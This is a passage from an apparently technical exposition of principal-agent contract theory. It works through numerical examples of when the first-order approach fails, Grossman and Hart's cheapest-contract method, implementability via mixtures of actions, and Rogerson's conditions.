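The point z = 1, a = 0.9575 solves the original problem but not the relaxed one, because the principal's loss is still falling there as z rises along the stationary curve. Raising z by 0.01 along the curve would reduce the loss by about 0.02, while a would fall by only 0.0005. In the original problem, the principal cannot gain from this increase because the agent would respond by jumping to a = −0.958, which would raise the loss to about 4.8.

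The Lagrange conditions also show that the point is not stationary for the relaxed problem. At a stationary point, the derivatives of the loss with respect to z and a would be the same multiple of the corresponding derivatives of the constraint U′(a) = 0. The loss has derivatives −2 and −0.085, and the constraint has derivatives −0.085 and −1.70. The multiplier would have to be about 23.6 for z and 0.05 for a, so no single multiplier satisfies both conditions.

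One stationary point of the relaxed problem is z = 1.979 and a = −0.980, and the agent would in fact choose this a given this z. A principal who checked every stationary point this way would settle on this one and lose nearly four times as much as necessary.

| Contract | Action intended | Action taken | Loss expected | Loss incurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed solution, z = 1.991 | 0.895 | −0.980 | 0.011 | 3.92 |
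| Stationary point that passes the check, z = 1.979 | −0.980 | −0.980 | 3.92 | 3.92 |
| True optimum, z = 1 | 0.9575 | 0.9575 | 1.002 | 1.002 |

Bai, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Directional first order approach for a class of bilevel programs*, explain the failure geometrically. Near the true optimum, the stationary curve and the set of actions the agent really chooses coincide for z up to 1 but differ for z above 1. The zero-slope condition therefore describes the agent's behaviour correctly on only one side of the optimum, and they use this fact to build a one-sided version of the method. Mirrlees's own remedy was to add inequalities, now called no-jump constraints, that compare the intended action with distant ones.

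The relaxed solution's loss of 0.011 is still a correct lower bound on the principal's loss, but the true minimum is 1.002, so the bound is almost useless.

### A counterexample with wages

Mirrlees's example proves that a stationary point is not enough, but it doesn't look much like an employment contract. Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont, in a textbook passage Kirkegaard quotes, call it "admittedly abstract". One can read it loosely as a model with two outcomes, in which the agent gets z in one and nothing in the other, and exp(−(a + 1)²) is roughly the chance of being paid. Kirkegaard also offers a replacement with all the parts of the standard model.

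Output is worth either 5 or 9.4 to a risk-neutral principal. The agent has utility √w from a wage w, an outside utility of 2, and a choice of effort between 0 and 2/3. Effort a costs a, and the chance of the good outcome is

p(a) = a + (a² − a³)/2.

Extra effort becomes more productive up to a = 1/3 and less productive after that. Let v₁ be the agent's utility from pay after the bad outcome and v₂ the utility after the good one. The zero-slope condition and the participation constraint, which holds with equality, are

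(v₂ − v₁) p′(a) = 1 and v₁ + p(a)(v₂ − v₁) − a = 2.

For each effort above zero, these two equations determine the two utilities, and so the wages and the principal's expected profit. Expected profit is highest, at 1.033, when effort is 0.464 and the wages are 4.03 and 8.31.

At that effort the agent's utility is at a local maximum and equals 2, as intended. But if he makes no effort, he is sure to get the bad outcome and the wage of 4.03, which gives him utility of 2.007. He therefore makes no effort, and the principal is left with 5 − 4.03 = 0.97. The contract from the relaxed problem is thus worse for the principal than a constant wage of 4, which provides no incentive but would have left 1.

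To find the true optimum, we compare the agent's payoff from the intended effort a with his payoff from zero effort. If the contract makes the slope of his payoff zero at a, working gives him p(a)/p′(a) − a more than idleness does. This difference is nonnegative only if p(a)/a ≥ p′(a), meaning that effort is at least as productive on average as at the margin. For this p, the condition reduces to a ≥ 1/2. The principal's best choice is then a = 1/2, with wages of 4 and 8.35 and a profit of 1.031. As in Mirrlees's example, the agent is indifferent at the optimum between the intended action and a distant one. The solution to the relaxed problem lies below 1/2.

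The amounts at stake are small, but the example avoids two possible objections to Mirrlees's. It includes a participation constraint, and it satisfies the monotone likelihood ratio property, as any two-outcome model does when effort makes the better outcome more likely. So even when pay rises with output, which that property was introduced to ensure, the agent may still gain from a nonlocal deviation. The first-order approach fails here because effort is at first increasingly productive, which Rogerson's later conditions rule out. Such examples do not show that failure is common. Azevedo and Wolff find the approach broadly valid once the agent's outside utility is high enough.

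### When effort shifts the range of outputs

In all these examples the agent's utility is smooth, so the zero-slope condition at least holds at every interior action the agent would choose. The standard model ensures this by assuming that the set of possible outputs is the same for every action. Jiang (2025), in *An Implementation Relaxation Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, drops that assumption and finds the opposite error, in which the relaxed problem excludes an optimal contract. This matters for research on the pay of sales staff, where several models, following a 2000 paper by Paul Oyer, treat output as effort plus a random amount that is never negative and still use the first-order approach.

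In Jiang's example, output is x = a + ξ, where ξ follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so an agent who exerts effort a always produces at least a. Both parties are risk neutral, pay cannot be negative, effort costs a²/2, and the agent's outside utility is 1. Average output minus the cost of effort is a + 1 − a²/2, which peaks at 1.5 when a = 1. Since the agent must receive an expected utility of at least 1, the principal's expected profit is at most 0.5.

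A bonus of 1.5 for any output of at least 1 achieves this. With effort below 1, the chance of the bonus is exp(−(1 − a)), and the agent's utility rises until a = 1. Beyond that point the bonus is certain, and more effort only adds to the cost. The slope of the agent's utility therefore jumps from 0.5 just below 1 to −1 just above it, without passing through zero. The agent's utility has a single peak, but the best action is at a kink.

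The relaxed problem excludes this and every other bonus contract. If effort is below the quota, the rate at which the expected bonus rises with effort equals the expected bonus. The slope of the agent's payoff is therefore zero only if the expected bonus is a, which leaves the agent with a − a²/2. This is at most 0.5, so the agent would refuse the job. If effort is above the quota, the slope is always negative.

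Someone relying on the shortcut would conclude that bonuses cannot work in this setting and might turn to a commission. The best commission, 73.2% of output, induces an effort of 0.732. It gives the principal 0.464, less than the 0.5 from the bonus, so the shortcut ranks these two common pay schemes in the wrong order.

How much the principal loses by using the shortcut depends on which contracts she considers. A contract that pays the agent nothing for output up to 1/2 and all output beyond that also makes the agent choose a = 1 and leaves the principal with 0.5. The agent's payoff under this contract has zero slope at a = 1, so the relaxed problem includes it. In this example, a principal free to use any contract need not lose anything by using the shortcut, but one choosing only between a bonus and a commission would choose the wrong one. In general, though, a problem that leaves out some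 of the original problem's candidates is not a relaxation, so its value may not be a bound on the original's value.

Jiang's remedy relies on the fact that, when both parties are risk neutral, the principal's expected profit depends only on the agent's effort a and utility u. It equals average output minus c(a) minus u. The pairs (a, u) that contracts can implement are hard to describe, so the method replaces them with a larger set that is easy to describe. Expected pay must be c(a) + u, and each unit of it adds to the incentive to work by at most the highest score of any output. A positive effort is therefore possible only if the highest score is at least c′(a)/(c(a) + u). The principal finds the most profitable pair that meets this condition and then looks for a contract that implements it. Any such contract is optimal. Suppose that output is at least a and exceeds any higher level x with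 probability (a/x)², that effort costs a³, and that the outside utility is 0. The score is 2/a at every possible output, average output is 2a, and the condition becomes u ≥ a³/2. Maximising 2a − a³ − u gives a = 2/3 and u = 4/27. A bonus of 4/9 for output of at least 2/3 implements this pair and gives the principal a profit of 0.889, compared with a first best of 1.089. The agent's payoff has a kink at this effort, but the method still works because it never requires the payoff's slope to be zero. If no contract implements the best pair, the calculation gives only an upper bound on profit.

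## Grossman and Hart's alternative: the cheapest scheme for a fixed action

In *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem* (1983), Grossman and Hart started from Mirrlees's critique and offered a procedure that keeps every incentive inequality. For each action, the principal finds the cheapest contract under which the agent is willing to choose it. She then subtracts the average wage under that contract from the average output the action produces, and picks the action with the largest difference.

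Splitting the problem this way does not change the solution. If the best combination of action and contract did not use the cheapest contract for its action, the principal could do better by switching to a cheaper one and keeping the action. Sekiguchi (2001) explains in *On the Implementability Condition in Agency Models* that the split helps because the search for the cheapest contract is often a tractable convex program, while the original problem is not.

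### Three levels of effort

Suppose an agent can choose low, medium or high effort, and the result is either a success, worth 300 to the principal, or a failure, worth 100. The agent's utility from a wage w is √w, and his outside utility is 10. The last column of the table gives the constant wage the principal would pay for each effort if she could observe the effort.

| Effort | Chance of success | Cost to the agent | Wage if observable |
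|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0 | 100 |
| Medium | 0.4 | 3 | 169 |
| High | 0.8 | 4 | 196 |

Fix high effort as the intended action. Let v be the agent's utility from pay after a failure and v + g his utility from pay after a success. An effort that succeeds with probability p and costs c then gives him v + pg − c. He accepts the job and works hard if

v + 0.8g − 4 ≥ 10,

0.4g ≥ 1 (high effort is at least as good as medium),

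0.6g ≥ 4 (high effort is at least as good as low).

Because the wage is the square of the utility it provides, the average wage equals the square of the average utility plus the variance of utility. Under high effort, the average wage is (v + 0.8g)² + 0.16g². The principal therefore wants the average utility from pay to be 14, the lowest the agent will accept, and the gap g to be as small as the incentive inequalities allow.

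When there are only a few actions, the nearest equivalent of the first-order approach is to compare high effort only with its neighbour, medium effort. A principal who did this would choose a gap of 2.5. Low effort would then give the agent 12.5 instead of 10, so he would choose low effort. To deter low effort as well, the gap must be 20/3, or about 6.67.

| | Checking medium effort only | Checking both |
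|---|---|---|
| Utility gap | 2.5 | 6.67 |
| Wage after success | 210.25 | 235.11 |
| Wage after failure | 144 | 75.11 |
| Agent's utility from low effort | 12.5 | 10 |
| Agent's utility from medium effort | 10 | 8.33 |
| Agent's utility from high effort | 10 | 10 |
| Average wage under high effort | 197 | 203.11 |
| Profit the principal expects | 63 | 56.89 |
| Profit she makes | −17.25 | 56.89 |

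The principal pays 203.11 on average to get high effort. She would pay 196 if she could observe effort, so hidden action costs her an extra 7.11 at this effort level.

To complete the procedure, she needs the same figure for the other two actions. A constant wage of 100 induces low effort and leaves her 140 − 100 = 40. No contract induces medium effort, for reasons explained below, and Stole records the cost of such an action as infinite. High effort is therefore best, with a profit of 56.89. If the principal could observe effort, she would want high effort whenever a success was worth at least 160 more than a failure. When effort is hidden, the difference has to be at least about 172.

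### Why the search for the cheapest contract is convex

In general there are finitely many outputs x_i, and the probability of x_i under action a is f(x_i|a). Write v_i for the agent's utility from the wage he receives after x_i, and h(v) for the wage that gives utility v. The cheapest contract for an intended action a* solves the problem

minimise Σ_i f(x_i|a*) h(v_i)

subject to

Σ_i f(x_i|a*) v_i − c(a*) ≥ U0,

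Σ_i f(x_i|a*) v_i − c(a*) ≥ Σ_i f(x_i|a) v_i − c(a) for every other action a.

When the principal chooses utilities instead of payments, every constraint is linear. The objective is convex because each additional unit of utility takes more money than the last.

Whether the contracts that induce high effort form a convex set depends on whether we describe them by wages or by utilities. In the example, wages of 256 after a success and 81 after a failure induce high effort, and so do wages of 1,369 and 900. The wages halfway between them, 812.5 and 490.5, do not, because they give the agent a utility of 23.42 from low effort and only 23.23 from high effort. The set is therefore not convex in wages. In utilities, the two original contracts are (16, 9) and (37, 30), both with a gap of 7. The contract halfway between them, (26.5, 19.5), has the same gap and still induces high effort. It also costs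 less, with wages of 702.25 and 380.25, each 110.25 below the halfway wages.

Sekiguchi adds that there is only one cheapest contract if the agent is strictly risk averse. When the number of actions is also finite, the Kuhn–Tucker theorem, which extends Lagrange's method to inequalities, gives conditions that identify it:

1/u′(w_i) = λ + Σ_j μ_j [1 − f(x_i|a_j)/f(x_i|a*)] for every output x_i.

The sum covers all the other actions a_j. Each has its own multiplier μ_j, which cannot be negative and is zero if the agent strictly prefers a* to a_j. This formula replaces the score in the earlier pay formula with a list of comparisons. As output rises, some comparisons can raise pay while others lower it, so the formula does not ensure that pay rises with output, and Grossman and Hart's general results on the form of pay are weak.

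In the example, 1/u′(w) is twice the utility from the wage, so it equals 30.67 after a success and 17.33 after a failure. The bracket for low effort is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75 after a success and 1 − 0.8/0.2 = −3 after a failure. The conditions hold with λ = 28 and multipliers of 3.56 on low effort and zero on medium effort. All the constraints hold too, which proves that the contract is the cheapest. Because the constraints cover every action, the principal doesn't have to check afterwards whether another action would give the agent more utility.

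### What the assumptions do

The procedure assumes that the agent's preferences over income lotteries do not depend on his action. If he prefers a certain 100 to an even chance of 0 or 250 when he is idle, he must also prefer it when he is working hard. Stole writes the most general utility function with this property as K(a)u(w) − c(a), where K(a) is positive. The usual form u(w) − c(a) is the case where K(a) is always 1.

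This assumption keeps the constraints linear. For any given action, the agent's utility is a multiple of v_i minus a constant, so every inequality can be written in terms of the same v_i. Suppose instead that effort costs the agent money, so that his utility is √(w − 4) if he works and √w if he does not. If v is his utility from a wage when he works, the same wage gives him √(v² + 4) when he is idle. This is a curved function of v, so the contracts that satisfy the constraints need not form a convex set. The constraints do stay linear if the agent has constant absolute risk aversion. With utility −exp(−r(w − c(a))), the money cost of effort only multiplies −exp(−rw) by exp(rc(a)), which fits the general form.

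With the usual form, lowering every v_i by the same small amount reduces the agent's utility from all actions equally, so the incentive inequalities still hold and the principal saves money. She can keep lowering them until the participation constraint holds with equality. This argument fails when both K(a) and c(a) vary with the action. Stole notes that the principal may then do better to leave the agent with more than his outside utility, because a richer agent can be cheaper to motivate.

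The argument also works only if the principal can lower the agent's utility by any amount through the wage. Stole therefore assumes that utility falls without limit as the wage approaches its lower bound. Square-root utility violates this assumption because it cannot fall below zero, but this doesn't affect the example, where both wages are well above zero. It would matter if the outside utility were 1 instead of 10. The agent would then need an average utility of 5 from pay, and a gap of 20/3 would require a utility of −1/3 after a failure. Since that is impossible, the principal would do best to pay nothing after a failure and 44.44 after a success, which gives the agent 4/3 net of effort, above his outside utility of 1.

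With finitely many outputs, a contract is a finite list of numbers. Every output must also have a positive probability under every action, and these probabilities must not come arbitrarily close to zero. The second requirement follows from the first if there are finitely many actions, or if the actions form a closed, bounded range and the probabilities change continuously with the action.

Together these conditions ensure that a cheapest contract exists. Without them, it might always be possible to find a cheaper one. In the example, the principal can limit the search to contracts with an average wage of at most 210. The average utility from pay is at least 14, so its variance is at most 210 − 196 = 14. Since failure has probability 0.2, the utility after a failure can differ from the average by at most √(14/0.2), or about 8.4. The limit is smaller for success, which is more likely. The principal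 is therefore searching a closed and bounded set of utilities, on which a continuous function always has a minimum. The bound on each utility loosens as the rarest output becomes rarer, and there is no bound if the probabilities have no positive lower limit.

Rare outputs can also make hidden action almost harmless. Suppose a new kind of disaster has probability 1/2 when the agent is idle and only 0.001 when he works, and that working lowers his utility by 4. Cutting his utility by about 8 after a disaster deters idleness, and with square-root utility this adds only about 0.06 to the average wage. If disaster never happened when he worked, the threat would not raise the average wage at all.

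### Actions that no contract can induce

Medium effort succeeds with probability 0.4 and has a disutility of 3. For the agent to prefer it to low effort, the utility gap g must be at least 15, since 0.2g ≥ 3. But he prefers it to high effort only if the gap is at most 2.5. No gap meets both conditions, so no payment scheme can induce medium effort.

This is because the agent can get the same odds of success at a lower effort cost. If he makes low effort with probability 2/3 and high effort with probability 1/3, he succeeds with probability (2/3)(0.2) + (1/3)(0.8) = 0.4, at an average cost of 4/3. Any contract pays the same on average for this mixture as for medium effort, so the mixture leaves him 5/3 better off. He need not actually randomise. His payoff from the mixture is an average of his payoffs from low and high effort, so at least one of them must be as good for him as the mixture,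 and therefore better than medium effort.

The principal who checked only medium effort was therefore guarding against an action that the agent would never have taken. If high effort is at least as good for the agent as low effort, it is better than medium effort by at least 5/3, so the inequality against medium effort is redundant.

Hermalin and Katz (1991), in *Moral Hazard and Verifiability*, showed that such mixtures are the only obstacle. Their theorem concerns finitely many actions and outputs. It states that an action a* is implementable if and only if there are no weights γ_j on the other actions, nonnegative and adding up to one, such that

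Σ_j γ_j f(x_i|a_j) = f(x_i|a*) for every output x_i, and Σ_j γ_j c(a_j) < c(a*).

The proof uses linear duality. We can set the participation constraint aside, because adding the same amount to every v_i makes the contract acceptable without changing how the agent ranks his actions. So a* is implementable if some list of utilities satisfies

Σ_i [f(x_i|a*) − f(x_i|a_j)] v_i ≥ c(a*) − c(a_j) for every other action a_j.

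Treat this as a linear program that minimises the constant 0 subject to these inequalities. Every linear program has a dual, which has one variable for each constraint of the original. In this case the dual is to

maximise Σ_j y_j [c(a*) − c(a_j)]

subject to y_j ≥ 0 for every j, and

Σ_j y_j [f(x_i|a*) − f(x_i|a_j)] = 0 for every output x_i.

Setting every y_j to zero satisfies these constraints, so the dual has a feasible solution. The duality theorem then implies that the original program has one if and only if the dual's objective is bounded. Multiplying a feasible y by any positive number gives another feasible y and multiplies the objective by that number. So if any feasible y makes the objective positive, the objective is unbounded and a* is not implementable. Otherwise, the maximum is zero and a* is implementable.

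If y is feasible and has a positive objective, dividing each y_j by their sum gives weights γ_j that add up to one. The equality constraints of the dual then require the mixture to reproduce the probabilities of a*, and the positive objective means that the mixture costs less than a*. Conversely, the weights of any such mixture are a feasible y with a positive objective, which completes the proof.

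For medium effort, the weights are 2/3 on low effort and 1/3 on high. Multiplying 0.2g ≥ 3 by 2/3 and −0.4g ≥ −1 by 1/3 and adding the results gives 0 ≥ 5/3. This is false whatever the gap g is, so no choice of pay satisfies both inequalities.

The theorem assumes that pay can provide whatever differences in utility the incentives require. Sekiguchi ensures this by assuming that utility has no upper or lower limit. A floor on wages does not affect the conclusion if utility has no upper limit, since the principal can raise all the utilities by the same amount until every wage is above the floor.

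With only two outputs, a graph can show whether an action is implementable. Each action is a point, with its probability of success on the horizontal axis and its cost on the vertical axis. An action is implementable if no line segment joining two other points passes below it. At medium effort's success probability of 0.4, the segment from low effort to high effort has height 4/3, so medium effort would be implementable if it cost 4/3 or less.

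The same picture applies to Kirkegaard's example with wages, in which the recommended effort under the first-order approach was 0.464. An agent who makes no effort with probability 0.0725 and an effort of 0.5 otherwise has the same chance of the good outcome as under the recommended effort, 0.5217, at an average effort cost of 0.4637. The recommended effort costs the agent slightly more, so no contract could have induced it.

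### What makes an action implementable

A mixture must reproduce the probability of every output, which becomes harder as the principal observes more. Sekiguchi notes that an action is implementable if some output is more likely under it than under any other action, because an average of smaller probabilities cannot equal a larger one. Under the monotone likelihood ratio property, the best output is more likely under the highest effort than under any other, so the principal can always induce the highest effort.

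Suppose that the principal in the example can divide failures into near misses and complete failures, with these probabilities:

| Effort | Success | Near miss | Complete failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Medium | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| High | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The mixture that gives the same chance of success as medium effort now produces a near miss with probability 1/6, compared with 1/2 under medium effort, so medium effort is now implementable. One contract that implements it gives the agent a utility of 13.6 from pay after either a success or a near miss and 7.6 after a complete failure. After subtracting the disutility of effort, medium and low effort both give him 10, and high effort gives him 9. The average wage is 172.24, only 3.24 above the wage for observable medium effort.

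The principal may be unable to induce the action she would choose if she could observe effort. Suppose, in the two-output example, that medium effort costs 1.4 instead of 3 and a success is worth 155 more than a failure. If effort were observable, medium effort would need a wage of 11.4², or 129.96, and would give the principal 1.04 more than low effort and 4.04 more than high. But when effort is hidden, no contract can induce medium effort, because it costs more than 4/3. Sekiguchi shows that this cannot happen if the same action would also be best with a risk-neutral agent. The principal can then set the agent's utility from pay equal to the value of the output minus a constant, which gives him the same incentives as a risk-neutral agent who had bought the output.

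Whether the first-best action is implementable matters most when the parties can renegotiate. Hermalin and Katz consider a principal who sees the action but cannot prove it in court. In the example, she can offer the contract with wages of 235.11 and 75.11, watch the agent work hard, and then propose a constant wage of 196 before the result is known. This gives him the same utility as the risky contract, so he accepts, and she saves 7.11. If he had made low effort, the risky contract would have given him a utility of only 10, and she would have offered a constant wage of 100. His incentives are unchanged, so hidden action no longer costs her anything. But she still needs an initial contract that induces the action, so renegotiation doesn't help if the action isn't implementable.

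The theorem also depends on the agent averaging over the possible payments. In *Ambiguous Contracts*, Dütting, Feldman and colleagues (2023) study an agent who does not know which of several pay schedules will apply and judges each action by the worst of them. In one example, two actions cost 1 each and lead for certain to different good outcomes, while a third costs 3 and leads to each of those outcomes half the time. No ordinary contract induces the third action, because tossing a coin between the other two gives the same outcomes at a cost of 1. But the principal can announce two schedules, one paying 6 for the first good outcome only and the other paying 6 for the second only. Either of the cheaper actions might then earn nothing, whereas the third earns 3 on average under both schedules, so the pessimistic agent is willing to choose it. If the agent can randomise between actions himself,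 the principal gains nothing from ambiguity.

### Indifference and the price of a margin

Under the cheapest contract for high effort, the agent gets exactly 10 from both high and low effort. Such a tie occurs at the optimum for every action except the least costly one. Dean (2017) gives the argument in *G5212*, a set of lecture slides. Suppose the agent strictly preferred the intended action to every less costly one. The constraints against those actions would be slack, and dropping slack constraints from a convex program doesn't change its solution. The intended action would then be the least costly of those remaining, so the cheapest contract would pay a constant wage. But under a constant wage the agent would choose the least costly action of all instead of the intended one, which is a contradiction.

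Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, justify the usual assumption that an indifferent agent chooses the action the principal prefers by pointing out that a small change in the contract would make the agent's preference strict. We can use convexity to find such a change. If we move the cheapest contract's utilities slightly towards those of any contract under which the agent strictly prefers the intended action, the agent strictly prefers that action under the new contract too, and the average wage barely rises.

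In the example, making high effort better than low effort by m units of utility requires 0.6g = 4 + m. The average wage is then

196 + (4/9)(4 + m)².

A margin of 0.6 raises the gap to 7.67 and the average wage to 205.40, 2.29 more than with no margin. The multiplier of 3.56 on the constraint against low effort gives a quick estimate of this increase, 0.6 × 3.56 = 2.13. The estimate is slightly too low because each further unit of margin adds more to the average wage as the gap widens. A margin of 2 would raise the average wage by 8.89 over no margin.

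| Margin over low effort | Wage after success | Wage after failure | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 235.11 | 75.11 | 203.11 |
| 0.6 | 241.28 | 61.88 | 205.40 |
| 2 | 256 | 36 | 212 |

The margin protects the principal against some errors in her figures. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen warn in their survey that optimal contracts are sensitive to small changes in the probabilities and costs. If low effort succeeds with probability 0.21 instead of 0.2, it gives the agent 10.07 under the contract without a margin. He stops working hard, and the principal's profit falls from 56.89 to 33.29. With a margin of 0.6, he keeps working hard as long as low effort succeeds with a probability below 0.278. The margin does not protect her if she underestimates his outside utility, since the contract still offers him only 10.

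Sometimes no scheme can make the agent strictly prefer the intended action. If medium effort cost exactly 4/3, only a gap of exactly 20/3 would implement it, and the agent would then be indifferent among all three efforts. A larger gap would lead him to choose high effort, and a smaller one low effort. He can be made to strictly prefer the intended action only if every mixture of other actions that reproduces its odds costs him strictly more.

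### A risk-neutral agent with a floor on pay

When the agent is risk neutral, utility and money are the same, so the expected wage is also linear in the v_i. If wages also cannot be negative, the cheapest contract for a given action solves a linear program. With n actions, the principal solves n of these programs and compares the results, which a computer can do quickly even when n is large. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) notes that each program either produces the cheapest contract for its action or shows that the action is not implementable.

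In the three-effort example, if the agent has u(w) = w and an outside utility of 0, the principal induces high effort by paying him nothing after a failure and 20/3 after a success. The average wage is 16/3, or about 5.33, although the effort costs him only 4. He keeps the other 4/3 because low effort would also earn him 0.2 × 20/3 = 4/3, and the principal can't recover it by charging him after a failure, since wages can't fall below zero. The participation constraint is slack, whereas it held with equality for the risk-averse agent. Without this floor on wages, the principal could sell him the output and pay only 4 on average.

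If a linear program has a solution, it has one at a corner of the feasible set, so some cheapest contract pays for at most n − 1 of the outputs, however many there are. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen give an example with three actions and outcomes worth 0, 1 and 7. The best contract pays 3 for the outcome worth 7 and nothing otherwise, and the agent is again indifferent between the costliest action and the second costliest.

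### A continuum of outputs or actions

If output can take any value in a range, the contract is a function instead of a finite list of numbers. The constraints are still linear and the expected wage is still convex, so the problem remains convex. But the argument that a cheapest contract exists no longer works, because it relied on a positive lower limit to the probability of each output. With normally distributed output and no limit on punishment, the principal can get ever closer to the first best by using harsher penalties at less likely outputs, but can never reach it, so no cheapest contract exists.

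A continuum of actions is less of a problem for the search for the cheapest contract. Each action adds one linear constraint, and the contracts that satisfy any number of linear constraints form a convex set. But there are infinitely many possible multipliers, and the principal doesn't know in advance which of them are positive. She can instead check a finite grid of actions, but the agent may then prefer an action between the grid points. Suppose the agent in the example can also choose an effort that succeeds with probability 0.25 and costs 0.2. Under the contract with wages of 235.11 and 75.11, this effort gives him 10.13, so he no longer works hard. Adding this action to the list raises the necessary gap from 6.67 to 6.91 and the average wage by 0.53.

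A margin can protect against such omissions when the missing actions are close to low effort, but not when they are close to the intended action. If utility changes continuously with effort, an effort just below the intended one gives the agent almost the same utility, so the intended effort cannot beat every alternative by a fixed margin. The principal can still require a margin over distant actions and accept that the agent may choose an effort slightly different from the intended one.

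Comparing actions also becomes harder, because the principal needs to find the cheapest wage scheme for each of infinitely many actions. The wage cost need not be convex in the action and may be infinite over whole ranges. In Kirkegaard's example, it is infinite for every effort strictly between 0 and 1/2, so the principal has to compare zero effort with an interval of much higher efforts. Ke and Ryan fixed the action, as Grossman and Hart did, to study the structure of optimal contracts, but needed a different method to solve the whole problem with continuous actions.

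## Rogerson's conditions on how effort changes output

The agent who faced a quota gave up because his chance of earning the bonus was an S-shaped function of effort, so the first units of effort barely raised it. In Kirkegaard's example with wages, too, each unit of effort was at first more productive than the last. Rogerson's 1985 theorem, the first rigorous defence of the first-order approach, excludes both cases. It states that the approach is valid if the distribution of output satisfies two conditions, the monotone likelihood ratio property and convexity of the distribution function.

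Convexity of the distribution function requires F(x|a), the probability that output is x or less, to be a convex function of effort at every output x. For any two efforts a and a′ and any weight γ between 0 and 1,

F(x|γa + (1 − γ)a′) ≤ γF(x|a) + (1 − γ)F(x|a′).

If F is smooth, this means F_aa(x|a) ≥ 0. The chance of exceeding x is 1 − F(x|a), so each further unit of effort must add no more to that chance than the unit before. Diminishing returns usually refers to average output, whereas this condition applies to every output level separately. Even if an agent's average output rises in proportion to effort, his chance of an outstanding result may rise at an increasing rate, which violates the condition.

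Mirrlees stated the theorem about ten years before Rogerson did. Stole dates it to a 1976 paper, while LiCalzi and Spaeter (2003), in *Distributions for the first-order approach to principal-agent problems*, date it to the 1975 paper in which Mirrlees presented his counterexample. According to Stole, the theorem was correct but the proof had a subtle omission. Rogerson found the same conditions independently and proved the theorem correctly. Economists usually call them the Mirrlees–Rogerson conditions.

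### Proving that pay rises with output

The proof first shows that pay never falls as output rises, and then that the agent's expected utility is concave in effort under any such contract. The first step does not follow directly from the pay formula, because that would require μ to be positive, and relying on Holmström's proof that it is would be circular.

Rogerson avoided the circle by relaxing the problem a second time. In place of the zero-slope condition U′(a) = 0, he required only

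U′(a) ≥ 0.

The principal now has to make sure that the agent would not gain by working slightly less, but she may use contracts under which he would like to work slightly more. Call the multiplier on this inequality δ. It cannot be negative, because loosening the inequality gives the principal more contracts to choose from and so cannot reduce her profit. The pay formula has the same form as before:

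1/u′(w(x)) = λ + δ f_a(x|a)/f(x|a).

Since δ is not negative and the score rises with x, the right-hand side never falls as output rises, and neither does the wage.

It remains to show that the agent's slope is zero at the solution, because otherwise the solution would not be feasible in the relaxed problem. If the principal were risk neutral and δ were zero, the formula would give a constant wage. The agent's slope would then be −c′(a), which is negative and violates the inequality. So with a risk-neutral principal δ must be positive, and because a constraint with a positive multiplier holds with equality, the slope is zero.

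The argument for a risk-averse principal takes one more step. If δ is zero, the two parties share the risk optimally, and each receives part of any extra output. The principal therefore gains when the agent works harder, because effort makes high outputs more likely. At her best choice of a, her gain from a little more effort plus λ times the agent's slope must equal zero. Her gain is not negative and λ is positive, so the agent's slope cannot be positive. The constraint rules out a negative slope, so the slope is zero.

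### Why the agent's utility has a single peak

Write v(x) = u(w(x)) for the agent's utility from the wage at output x, and let output range from x_L to x_H. Integrating by parts gives

U(a) = v(x_H) − ∫ v′(x) F(x|a) dx − c(a)

or, equivalently,

U(a) = v(x_L) + ∫ v′(x) [1 − F(x|a)] dx − c(a).

The second version treats the contract as a guaranteed utility v(x_L) plus a series of small bonuses, one for each output level x. The agent collects the bonus at x, worth v′(x)dx, if output passes x. If the contract jumps at some output, the bonus there is large.

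Differentiating twice with respect to effort gives

U″(a) = −∫ v′(x) F_aa(x|a) dx − c″(a).

Pay never falls as output rises, so v′(x) ≥ 0. The convexity condition makes F_aa(x|a) ≥ 0, and c″(a) ≥ 0 if the disutility of effort is convex. Then U″(a) ≤ 0 at every effort, so U is concave and any stationary point is a global maximum. Equivalently, the expected value of each bonus is concave in effort, so their sum is too. If pay fell over some range of outputs, the agent would face penalties for passing those levels. The expected value of a penalty is convex in effort, so the argument would no longer show that U is concave.

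The solution of Rogerson's doubly relaxed problem therefore satisfies all the original incentive inequalities. Because that problem allows everything that the relaxed and original problems allow, its solution also solves both of them, and all three problems have the same value. Any solution of the relaxed problem reaches this value too, so it also solves the doubly relaxed problem and therefore satisfies the original inequalities, which makes the first-order approach valid. The theorem concerns actions inside the agent's range, but Kirkegaard notes that the approach also works for the lowest and highest efforts. Under a rising contract, the lowest effort is best for the agent if the slope of his expected utility there is zero or negative, and the highest is best if the slope there is zero or positive.

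Kirkegaard (2017), in *A unifying approach to incentive compatibility in moral hazard problems*, gives a proof without second derivatives. It compares the real agent with an imaginary one whose output probabilities and costs change linearly with effort, along tangents to the real agent's at the intended action a*. If the slope of the real agent's expected utility is zero at a*, the imaginary agent gets the same utility, U(a*), from every action. A convex function lies on or above its tangent, so at any other effort the true F(x|a) is at least as large as the imaginary one for every x. The real agent is therefore no more likely than the imaginary agent to exceed any output level, and his costs are at least as high. Under a contract that rises with output, he cannot get more than U(a*) by choosing another action.

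### Effort as a number of attempts

The standard example that passes both tests is

F(x|a) = x^a for x between 0 and 1 and a > 0,

which Rogerson credited to Steven Matthews. The second derivative in a is x^a (log x)², which is never negative, and the score is 1/a + log x, which rises with x. If a is a whole number, this is the distribution of the best of a independent draws, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. We can imagine an agent who tries out a ideas and keeps the best. Each further idea is less likely to matter, because the best so far may already be good.

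The table compares the chance that this agent's result exceeds 0.8 with the chance that normally distributed output, with mean a and standard deviation 1, exceeds the earlier quota of 4.

| Effort | Best of a draws exceeds 0.8 | Added by the last unit | Normal output exceeds 4 | Added by the last unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | | 0.001 | |
| 2 | 0.360 | 0.160 | 0.023 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 0.488 | 0.128 | 0.159 | 0.136 |
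| 4 | 0.590 | 0.102 | 0.500 | 0.341 |
| 5 | 0.672 | 0.082 | 0.841 | 0.341 |
| 6 | 0.738 | 0.066 | 0.977 | 0.136 |

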